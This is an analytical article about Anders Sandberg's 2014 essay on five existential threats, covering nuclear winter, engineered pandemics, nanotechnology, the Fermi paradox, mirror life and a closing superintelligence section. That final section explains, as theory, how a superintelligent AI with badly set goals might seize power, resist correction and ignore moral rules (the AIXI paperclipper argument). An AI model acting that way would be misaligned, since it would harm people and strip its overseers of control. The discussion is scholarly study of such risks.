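# Anders Sandberg's "The five biggest threats to human existence" (2014)

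## Sandberg, his institute and the essay's general argument

*The five biggest threats to human existence* is a short essay by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, published it at the end of May 2014. Sandberg named nuclear war, bioengineered pandemics, superintelligence, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns" as the greatest threats to human survival. Superintelligence here means an intelligence far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and nanotechnology means control over matter down to single atoms and molecules. Before listing the threats, Sandberg makes a general argument about why people neglect extinction and why they should not, and his choice of the five depends on this argument.

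### Sandberg and the Future of Humanity Institute

Sandberg trained as a computer scientist in Stockholm. His 2003 doctoral thesis in computational neuroscience dealt with neural network models of memory, according to the University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg* page. He came to Oxford in 2006 to work on the ethics of human enhancement (the use of drugs or other technology to raise human abilities above their normal level) and joined FHI the following year. There he turned increasingly to catastrophic risk and to reasoning about very improbable events. With Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand, he published the finding that when a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is often much larger.

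The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. Sandberg (2024) recounts its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he describes as neither unbiased nor complete. Human enhancement was an early focus. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on artificial intelligence grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Sandberg dates the institute's turn towards AI to a conference in January 2011. FHI had been moving towards AI for more than three years when he wrote the essay, but he still listed nuclear war first.

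The institute had grown to about 40 staff shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy then froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, but concedes that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics. Haggstrom (2024), who had followed FHI's work for more than a decade, credited it with helping to inspire several later institutes, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid*, a Swedish essay of November 2026 on the race to build advanced AI, Sandberg recalls discussing the dangers of self-improving AI among futurists in the 1990s and later at FHI.

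### The Reddit session

On 12 May 2014 The Conversation hosted a public question-and-answer session on Reddit with Sandberg and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. The session reached Reddit's front page, according to a notice from the institute. The highlights came out the next day as *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain* (2014).

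Asked what posed the greatest threat to humanity, Sandberg called nuclear war "still the biggest direct threat". He expected threats from biotechnology to increase in the near future, and thought that nanotechnology and AI might become very risky later. He also said that human stupidity is in a sense the greatest threat, because overconfidence leads people to ignore contrary evidence and adopt dangerous policies. The essay followed at the end of the month, and its five threats include all of these except stupidity.

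### What counts as an existential risk

Sandberg describes existential risks as those that "threaten to wipe out humanity". The work he draws on, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), uses the term more broadly. It sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Existential risks are both global and terminal, which means they threaten either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

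Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, refined the definition. The extinction has to be premature, and the potential that humanity loses has to be a potential for desirable development. The word "premature" is there for a reason. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity must die out at some time, if only because the universe will run down, and nobody could sensibly plan against that. Bostrom also listed three ways of failing besides extinction:

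- Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as something close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.
- Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair.
- Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them.

Bostrom remarked that most discussion had dealt only with extinction, and the essay fits that description. It comes closest to discussing failures other than extinction when it briefly mentions tiny surveillance machines that could keep populations obedient.

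### The argument before the list

Sandberg begins by noting that people have long predicted the end of the world and that writers such as H. G. Wells imagined the far future in detail, but none of this could have changed the outcome. Earlier generations had no means of causing their own extinction and hardly any means of preventing it. Bostrom had made the same point in 2002. Leaving aside the impact of a large comet or asteroid, he thought there had probably been no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, and certainly none that anyone could have done something about. People now build technologies that could end the species and others that might protect it.

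Sandberg attributes the small number of people working on the risk of human extinction to fatalism and the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people underestimate its probability, while they overestimate dangers that are often in the news. As evidence of neglect, the Future of Humanity Institute's *BBC News covers the FHI* repeats a BBC journalist's observation that more academic papers had been published in one year on snowboarding than on human extinction.

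Snyder-Beattie had given Reddit's users another explanation, that reducing existential risk is a public good that stretches across generations. Most of those who would benefit are not yet born, and people are bad at taking their welfare into account. The Future of Humanity Institute's report *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (September 2014) likewise attributes the lack of regulation to market and political circumstances. Better estimates should help to correct a bias in judgement, but if the trouble is that reducing risk is a public good, a government with perfect estimates would still spend too little on it.

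A reader who takes the warning about this heuristic seriously will also want to know how much of the essay's own ranking comes from the vividness of the cases. Nuclear war, which Sandberg ranks first, has the most memorable examples, and his argument for putting it there starts from the Cuban Missile Crisis. He may well be right about nuclear war even so.

Sandberg then describes what extinction would destroy. At the least, everyone alive would die and their goals would go unfulfilled. He thinks the loss would probably be far greater, because it would include the meaning that past generations created and all future lives, of which there could be an astronomical number. If consciousness or intelligence disappeared altogether, value itself might vanish from the universe. This last claim also requires that no other minds exist or will arise. In 2013, Bostrom considered whether a new intelligent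 species might evolve on Earth after humans and judged it very far from certain.

Before giving his list, Sandberg says it may change. Scientists recognised supervolcanoes as a danger only in the early 1970s, and nuclear war was impossible before the Manhattan Project, so more risks will probably appear. Others may turn out not to be real threats as people learn more, or may shrink because people act on them. He also argues that a danger is not worth worrying about if nothing can be done about it. His example is the gamma-ray burst, which he attributes to exploding galaxies (astronomers trace these bursts to collapsing stars and merging neutron stars). Priorities change when a remedy appears, as when sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics turned pestilence from an act of God into a matter of bad public health.

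The five threats may not all pass this last test. Under "unknown unknowns", Sandberg describes a threat that would be nearly unavoidable even for a civilisation that knew about it. By his own rule, such a threat is hardly worth worrying about, though it may be worth researching.

### Why these five, and not climate change or asteroids

The selection has a clear ancestor. In 2002 Bostrom listed sudden ways for humanity to die out, roughly in order of how probable he thought them. The first seven were:

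1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear holocaust
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans unknowingly live
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. an accident with nanotechnology
7. something unforeseen

Sandberg's five threats match the first seven entries on Bostrom's list, with the simulation removed and the two nanotechnology entries merged. Asteroids and comets were tenth on that list, and runaway global warming was eleventh.

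Sandberg briefly explains why he leaves out asteroids and climate change. An asteroid could kill everyone, but humanity would have to be very unlucky, since a typical mammal species lasts about a million years before natural causes of any kind end it. Climate change, "no matter how scary", is unlikely to make the entire planet uninhabitable. On Reddit he had called it more a threat to our way of life than to our lives.

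*The 5 Likeliest Roads to Ruin*, posted on the blog Future and Cosmos in July 2014, objected to Sandberg's list. It kept nuclear war and engineered pandemics but replaced the other three threats with environmental ruin, threats from space and resource depletion. On environmental ruin, the blogger argues that warming might melt methane hydrates, which are deposits of frozen gas, or acidify the oceans, and so cause more warming, possibly to the point of human extinction. The post gives no estimate of how likely that is. It also lists risks to "human civilization", whereas Sandberg's list is of threats to human existence. An oil shortage, for example, might bring down an industrial economy without threatening the species.

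Sandberg partly answers this by treating climate change as an indirect danger. He allows in the essay that it could compound other threats if defences against it break down, and on Reddit he gave two examples, trouble in agriculture and struggles over geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate).

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that anyone can draw a firm line between direct and indirect threats. They are criticising a later version of the distinction, in which Toby Ord of FHI separates "risks" from "risk factors", and they argue that nobody understands human society and the Earth system well enough for "such neat, surgical distinctions". The essay partly supports them, because its route from nuclear war to extinction is also indirect. Sandberg expects billions to starve in the cold that follows the war, and thinks other threats such as disease might then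 kill the scattered survivors. Nuclear winter would plausibly leave fewer people alive than climate change, and would plausibly do so faster. Omitting climate change is therefore defensible as a judgement of degree, but that judgement depends on how bad the worst warming could be, which is still disputed. In May 2026 the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm published an item headed "The climate debate underestimates the risk of catastrophic outcomes".

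### What kind of ranking it is

The title and the numbering suggest an order from most to least dangerous. Sandberg explicitly supports only the first place, writing that nuclear war is still the biggest threat to humanity's continued existence. He says of nanotechnology that "we cannot judge the likelihood". He thinks superintelligence is the item most likely to turn out either massive or a mirage, which expresses uncertainty and doesn't support any particular rank. Unknown threats, almost by definition, can't be ranked.

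The numbers 1 to 5 therefore don't rank the threats by probability. The Reddit answer suggests something closer to an order in time, with nuclear war as the current danger, biotechnology as the near-future one, and nanotechnology and AI later. The essay's order also runs roughly from threats with a historical record to threats with none. Sandberg states neither principle, and anyone who cites the essay as ranking AI third is reading more into it than he wrote.

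### The moral premise

Much of the urgency comes from the claim about future lives, which the essay asserts without support. Bostrom did the arithmetic in 2013. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there will be 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. The figures become vastly larger if humans settle in space or run minds on computers.

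As Bostrom acknowledges, the sum assumes that lives usually have positive value, that these values add up, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. It also rests on the empirical assumption that humanity would survive the billion years. Bostrom reports 10 to 20 per cent as a typical estimate of existential risk for this century. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every century, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries, and at a billion lives per century the stake would fall from 10^16 to about 10^10. The very large numbers therefore require the dangerous period to end. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025) is one attempt to explain how a global system of governance might end it by lowering the risk of extinction.

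Cremer and Kemp, who both worked in the field (Cremer at FHI), attack its moral assumptions. They argue that its standard definitions contain contested values: that humanity should become something more than human, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that the far future can outweigh the present. Few people hold all three views. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this strange. They propose that researchers study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

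This criticism weakens Sandberg's argument less than Bostrom's, because the essay is about extinction, which Cremer and Kemp grant that nearly everyone wants to avoid. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it keeps future people from being born. The minimum loss Sandberg counts, the death of everyone now living, also does not depend on a theory about the unborn. With some seven billion people alive in 2014, even a one in 100,000 chance of extinction in a given year came to 70,000 expected deaths.

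The smaller premise cannot support a sharp line between extinction and lesser disasters. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from the second to the third was a much greater loss than the step from the first to the second, because it destroys the whole future. But if only the deaths of people now alive count, the first step is 99 times greater than the second. On that view, a disaster that killed billions but left survivors to rebuild would be almost as bad as extinction, and the fact that climate change is unlikely to cause extinction would be a poor reason for leaving it out.

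## Nuclear war, pandemics, nanotechnology and unknown threats: the reasoning and later evidence

### The chance of a nuclear war

Of the five threats, Sandberg estimates a yearly probability only for nuclear war. He counts one crisis that almost became a nuclear war, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in the 69 years between 1945 and his essay. He assumes that such a crisis has a one-in-three chance of becoming a nuclear war. This gives a yearly chance of 1/69 × 1/3 = 1/207, which he rounds to one in 200. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be 1 − (206/207)^100, or about 38 per cent.

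Both inputs are uncertain. One event gives very little information about a rate, so the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one such crisis every 12 years to one every 2,700. With the one-in-three assumption, the yearly chance of war could be anywhere from 1 in 37 to 1 in 8,200. The one-in-three figure is a judgement about a crisis that ended peacefully, so nobody can check it. It is at the low end of President Kennedy's own range, "somewhere between one out of three and even", which *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) quotes from Robert Kennedy's memoir. Even odds would raise the estimate to 1 in 138.

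Sandberg recognises that the probability changes with international tensions, but he finds it implausible that the chance is much lower than 1 in 1,000 a year, because the history of Soviet-American deterrence is full of close calls and dangerous mistakes. A chance of 1 in 1,000 a year is nearly 10 per cent over a century. He doesn't derive this lower bound, and the Cuban crisis alone can't support it, since the interval above extends to one-eighth of the bound. The bound depends on how close the other incidents came to war.

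A nuclear war might also leave survivors. In the Reddit session Sandberg allowed that the chance of such a war causing extinction might be only 10 per cent or 1 per cent. Multiplying these figures by the yearly chance of nuclear war, 1 in 207, gives a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 2,070 or 1 in 20,700. He compares this with the yearly chance that a species dies out from natural causes, which he puts at about one in a million. The risk from nuclear war would then be some 50 to 500 times greater. The table repeats the calculation with his floor, and with the lower figure of 0.1 per cent that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use as an illustration.

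| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Multiple of the natural rate if 0.1% of wars cause extinction | If 1% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 207 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The gap closes only when both inputs are at their lowest.

### The natural extinction rate

Sandberg based his estimate of the natural extinction risk, one in a million per year, on the lifespan of mammal species. Snyder-Beattie, his partner in the Reddit session, later worked with two colleagues to test the natural rate against how long humanity has survived. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species facing a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are almost certain that the true risk is lower. If they instead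 reject any rate that gives less than a one-in-ten chance of survival, the upper bound falls to 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers this bound to 1 in 870,000.

These are upper bounds, and the real rate could be well below them. Estimates for mammals range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, depending on the method, so one in a million is a reasonable round figure. One objection is that only a species that had survived for a long time could make this calculation, however dangerous its past had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this effect and found that it would badly distort the result only if a species needed a long and almost fixed time to develop science. They consider that implausible, because modern behaviour appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it spread through Europe.

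The risk researcher Seth Baum cautions that early humans did not depend on a fragile global civilisation, so their survival may be a poor guide to how natural disasters would affect people now (cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's 2025 research review, *Extinction of the human species*). Even so, Sandberg's lowest Reddit figure for nuclear war, 1 in 20,700, is about four times the 1-in-87,000 ceiling. His comparison holds, provided that at least 1 per cent of nuclear wars would cause extinction.

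### Nuclear winter

That proviso depends mostly on the soot a nuclear war would produce. Sandberg expects a full-scale war to kill hundreds of millions of people directly or soon afterwards, which is far short of extinction. He considers fallout deadly locally but limited globally. Cobalt bombs, hypothetical weapons meant to kill everyone with fallout, are in his view barely possible physically. Nuclear winter, the cooling that soot could cause, is different because it would reach countries that no bomb had hit.

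The hottest fires in burning cities might lift smoke into the stratosphere. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that the smoke would stay aloft for years and spread around the globe, because the stratosphere has no rain to wash it out and mixes little with the air below. The soot would absorb sunlight and leave the surface darker, colder and drier, and harvests would fail across much of the world. Sandberg names the behaviour of the soot as the main uncertainty and writes that there are "no good ways of estimating this".

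Twelve years later that is still largely true. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review commissioned by the US Congress, traced the chain from detonation to famine and found large gaps in knowledge, especially about fire. Researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how high the smoke would rise or how quickly rain would remove it on the way up. They are also uncertain about the mix of black and organic carbon in the smoke, which affects how much sunlight the smoke absorbs and how long it lasts. The review committee criticised some earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist today. It proposed a war with 2,000 detonations as its largest scenario, but ran no models of its own.

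According to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), studies largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons expect much less. Ross suspects that institutional interests shape the laboratories' judgement. They may, but settling the dispute will take better measurements of fire and smoke.

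ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team's estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another team predicts less soot and milder effects. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist, has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s. He says published estimates of deaths range from none to the whole population of the Earth, in the announcement of his October 2026 lecture at Stanford, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). He adds that no federal agency has set up a programme for the research the National Academies recommended.

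Some newer studies model how smoke and nitrogen oxides from a nuclear war would damage the ozone layer. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports that Zhihong Zhuo's team in Montreal found that a fairly small war in the tropics could damage ozone as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a regional war producing 5 million tonnes of soot would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, with effects lasting a century. This harm would be serious, but far smaller than the harm from famine.

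A United Nations panel is preparing a broader assessment, which will go to the General Assembly in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) describes that work as still in progress in November.

Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive, so the famine models don't yield the 1 to 10 per cent chance of extinction in Sandberg's Reddit answer. Something else would have to kill the survivors, as he supposed when he mentioned disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins similarly think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would severely weaken humanity's ability to cope with anything else.

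### Engineered pandemics

Sandberg gives two reasons why natural pandemics are unlikely to end the species. Some people are usually resistant to a disease, and their children inherit more resistance. Evolution also works against a parasite that wipes out its hosts, which is why, he says, syphilis changed from a swift killer to a chronic illness as it spread through Europe. Snyder-Beattie made the second point in the Reddit session with Sandberg, saying that a very lethal disease tends to kill its host before it can spread far, so natural selection pushes infectivity and lethality in opposite directions. He estimated that a flu that kills a third of humanity occurs about once in 10,000 years.

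History broadly supports this. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and they know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could by itself end humanity. The worst human case they describe is the arrival of European diseases in the Americas, which by one estimate killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. Those diseases had not evolved to be mild in people with no previous exposure. Some people still survived, which suggests that variation between people and geographical distance protect a species more reliably than evolution towards milder disease does.

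Engineering removes the evolutionary limit. As Snyder-Beattie said, "there's no law of physics" against a disease that is both highly infectious and highly lethal. Sandberg's evidence is that a modified strain of mousepox was far more lethal than the natural virus and infected vaccinated mice, and that researchers had made bird flu more contagious. These results show that natural diseases don't set an upper limit on how dangerous an engineered one could be, but they don't show that anyone could make a pathogen that kills everybody, because people would still differ in resistance and some would still live in isolation.

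Sandberg judged the risk of someone deliberately releasing a devastating biological weapon to be low in 2014, but expected it to rise as biotechnology became cheaper and more groups could use it. Governments have done most of the work on biological weapons, and they want weapons they can control. Even so, they have killed more people with them than terrorists have. Sandberg notes that Japan's programme in the Second World War may have killed up to 400,000 people. He also mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to hasten the apocalypse with biological weapons and had more success with nerve gas.

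He relies on a power law for the scale of attacks, a distribution in which most attacks kill few people and a few kill very many. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted one to 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the probability of x deaths was proportional to x^(−2.4). Under this fit, each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll makes attacks only about 25 times as rare.

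Under such a law, an exponent between 2 and 3 gives a finite average but an infinite variance, so the average of any actual record depends heavily on whether it includes one of the rare, very large events. With an exponent of 2 or less, there is no finite average, and the recorded average tends to grow as the record lengthens. A record without a very large event will therefore make the risk look too low. Clauset and Woodard's exponent for international attacks was 1.93, although in reality the size of the world's population limits how many people an attack can kill. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest in the data, yet they put the chance of at least one attack of that size in the forty years at 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the curve they fitted.

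Sandberg writes that deaths from bioweapons seem to follow a power law. That goes further than the evidence from Clauset and Woodard, who studied terrorism of every kind and found biological and chemical attacks rare at all sizes. Sandberg's conclusion that "current numbers" make a global pandemic from bioterrorism very unlikely follows from a curve like theirs. Assuming 2,000 deadly attacks a year, extending the curve to an attack that kills a billion people gives a chance of roughly one in a billion a year. But the fit assumes that the process producing attacks stays the same, which Clauset and Woodard call unlikely in the long term. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, records that other statisticians also questioned whether attacks are independent and alike. If biotechnology is changing what small groups can do, as Sandberg argues, a curve fitted to past attacks can't measure the resulting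 danger.

By 2025 Sandberg's outline had become common. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also describe a technology that is getting cheaper and easier to use, and they think engineered disease is more likely to contribute to extinction alongside other disasters than to cause it alone. In one scenario they cite, a pandemic brings down civilisation by disrupting food, water, power and policing. Experts still disagree widely on the odds of extinction, and no large attack has occurred that would help settle the question.

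### Nanotechnology

Sandberg is concerned with nanotechnology in the sense of atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by placing each atom or molecule exactly. The best-known fear about it is "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves and consume everything. Sandberg sets this fear aside because it is hard to make machines that replicate themselves, which biology does much better. Somebody would also have to design the goo for that purpose, and anyone bent on destruction would find easier means.

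Sandberg worries more about ordinary rivalry between states. If a government could quickly and cheaply print weapons, along with the facilities to print more, a small lead could soon become decisive. If each side doubled its capacity every week, a side four weeks ahead would have sixteen times its rival's capacity. The side behind would know this, and both would be tempted to strike first before the gap widened. He also worries about smaller products, such as a "smart poison" that seeks out its victims, and about nuclear weapons coming within anyone's reach.

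There is some tension here, because facilities that make more facilities are also replicators. But the arms race requires only factories, which can have purified materials, a power supply and human operators. Grey goo would be harder to make because it would have to use whatever materials and energy it found.

The nanotechnology Sandberg feared has not yet been developed. In 1989 physicists at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, but moving single atoms under a microscope is far from manufacturing weapons. In March 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins still listed atomically precise manufacturing among technologies that are "theorised but as yet undeveloped", and gave it a single sentence. Nothing has refuted Sandberg's argument about arms races, since it applies only if the technology is developed, but of his four threats other than AI, nanotechnology has gained the least support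 since 2014.

### Unknown unknowns and the silent sky

Sandberg treats the absence of aliens as possible evidence of threats that nobody has thought of. The galaxy has an enormous number of stars, yet astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Something must stop nearly all matter from becoming a civilisation visible across space, and researchers call this obstacle the Great Filter. It may lie in humanity's past, if life or intelligence hardly ever arises, or in its future, if intelligent life tends to destroy itself. If it lies ahead, other civilisations presumably saw the danger coming and perished anyway, which is why Sandberg considers such a threat nearly unavoidable.

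Four years later, Sandberg helped to undermine this argument in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paper examines the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation lasts. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor. The result is often large, which makes it seem mysterious that we haven't detected any civilisations.

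A toy example shows how relying on single best guesses can mislead. The chance of a civilisation at any one star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its middle value of 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then be expected to have 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10^44. If each factor instead varies over its whole range, several are sometimes small together, which makes their product tiny, and the galaxy turns out empty 21 per cent of the time.

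For the terms of the Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues used ranges meant to reflect current knowledge. The widest by far was for how often life begins, which they took to be uncertain by many tens of orders of magnitude. The model gave an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32. Before taking into account that searches have found no other civilisations, it gave a 52 per cent probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent probability that it is alone in the observable universe. Including that evidence raises the first probability to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which observations are used.

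The silence also changes the estimates for the separate factors. An observation most changes the estimates that were least certain, so the silence cut the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but the median lifetime of a civilisation by at most a factor of about two. It is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare. A filter may still lie ahead, but the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. This result would change if scientists knew the odds of the early steps to within about seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that a civilisation becomes detectable were extremely uncertain.

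### What a bound on natural disasters leaves out

Sandberg argues that people can reason about unknown risks, and gives Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) as an example. They ask how often natural events might sterilise a planet or destroy a whole region of space. Earth's long survival can't answer this alone, because observers always find themselves somewhere that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore consider when Earth formed. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster reached their part of space. Earth formed late, some 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using the estimated ages of habitable planets, they conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that these catastrophes strike less than once in a billion years.

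A reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, finds a fundamental error in Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation. It treats a region as exposed to danger from the Big Bang onwards, even before its planets exist. That is appropriate for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would destroy everything in its path. It is not appropriate for a danger that strikes only existing planets, because early and late planets would then face the same risk per year of their existence. Hostile robots spreading through space, one of Tegmark and Bostrom's own examples, would be unlikely to stay in a region until a planet formed there. Tegmark and Bostrom have separate evidence about some other dangers. For example, none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole.

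Even where the bound holds, it covers only events whose frequency does not depend on human activity. Tegmark and Bostrom expressly exclude nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology, because a planet's age is not evidence about a danger that begins with an invention. Particle accelerators are an exception, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally and far more often. A filter in humanity's future would most likely be something that developing civilisations bring on themselves, so the bound is no reason to worry less about the threat Sandberg finds most unsettling.

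### Mirror life

Sandberg expected new existential risks to emerge, and in December 2024 scientists warned of one in *Science*. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) described the danger of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins summarise the concern that mirror bacteria would probably resist predators and escape the immune systems of humans, animals and plants, and so might spread widely and kill on a huge scale. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, report that the accompanying 300-page technical study also predicts the extinction of vulnerable plant and animal species, though they stress that the risks are uncertain.

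Nobody has made a mirror organism. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years for making one. The 38 scientists behind the warning concluded that "mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms should not be created". In February 2026, Ireland (2026) asked in *Danger in the mirror* what steps were under way to prevent a disaster.

The case bears out the prediction but fits the essay's fifth heading poorly, because people can avert this threat by not building the organism, while Sandberg's unknown threat is one that knowledge can't avert. It is closer to his second threat, since it would come from engineered biology, although he wrote there about diseases made nastier and not about a new kind of life. It also follows the pattern he described for risks that people recognise in time, because scientists identified the danger while it was still hypothetical and some of those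 best placed to create it asked for the work to stop.

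## Superintelligence: the essay's reasoning and how it has held up

Superintelligence has the longest entry in Sandberg's list. There was no past accident or near miss comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis for him to cite, so he argues from general claims about intelligence, goals and software.

### The steps of the argument

Sandberg doesn't number his steps, but the entry contains five premises and a conclusion:

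1. Intelligence gives power. A small advantage in problem-solving and group coordination put humans far ahead of the other apes, whose survival now depends on human decisions.
2. Intelligence does not bring good goals. An intelligent system is good at achieving whatever goals it has, including disastrous ones.
3. Human values are hard to state. They are diffuse and complex, and even people who could state them might not foresee everything their wishes imply.
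4. Software can improve in ways that brains can't. It can run faster on faster computers or spread across more of them, and programmers can revise it while it runs.
5. AI that is good enough at making better AI may set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability that would open a large gap in power between the system and everyone else.
6. If the goals of such a system are badly set, the result could be a disaster.

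Sandberg gives no source for the comparison with apes, and it only partly supports the premise. For most of their history, humans had little power over other species. Their power grew as groups accumulated knowledge and tools over many generations, so intelligence alone may take a long time to produce power. Copies of a program might gain power sooner, because they can share what they learn far faster than people.

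Sandberg supports the claim about goals with a link to Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, which argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"). Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a system that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely developers are to build a dangerous one.

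The 2014 essay leaves out the second thesis of Bostrom's paper, that systems with very different final goals would often have the same reasons to acquire resources, protect themselves and keep their goals from being changed. Without something like this thesis, the last step of Sandberg's argument is weak, since a machine with a badly set goal might just do a bad job. The thesis explains why the machine might also resist correction.

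Sandberg's premises about software and self-improvement draw on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that he also links to. Muehlhauser and Salamon list advantages a digital mind would have over a brain, including faster internal communication and being easier to copy and edit. They also stress how hard it is to specify human values. Sandberg describes one "smart system" facing the rest of the world, but the gap in power would be smaller if that system had rivals.

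### Would a superintelligence obey true moral rules?

Sandberg makes the mathematical-sounding claim that there is a proof that some kinds of superintelligence would ignore moral rules "even if they were true". He links to *Why we should fear the Paperclipper*, a February 2011 post on his own blog. In the paperclipper thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Many people reply that anything so intelligent would realise that its goal was absurd or wrong.

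To answer them, Sandberg uses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings that fits what it has observed, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. For each possible action, it multiplies the future reward under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's weight, then adds up the results. It chooses the action with the largest total. In the thought experiment, the reward comes from making paperclips.

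Suppose that "do not kill" is a true moral rule. The rule is not part of the sum AIXI maximizes, so it can affect AIXI's choice only if obeying it brings more reward, for instance because people would switch off a machine that killed. If killing brings more expected reward than not killing, AIXI kills, even though it could predict everything a moral philosopher would say.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on the design it assumes. AIXI has a fixed measure of success, chooses every action by that measure and cannot question it. Nobody can build it exactly, because it would need infinite computing power. The argument therefore shows that an amoral superintelligence is a coherent idea, but leaves open whether real developers would produce one. Sandberg ends the post by saying that he expects any real harm to come from a mistake that is harder to foresee.

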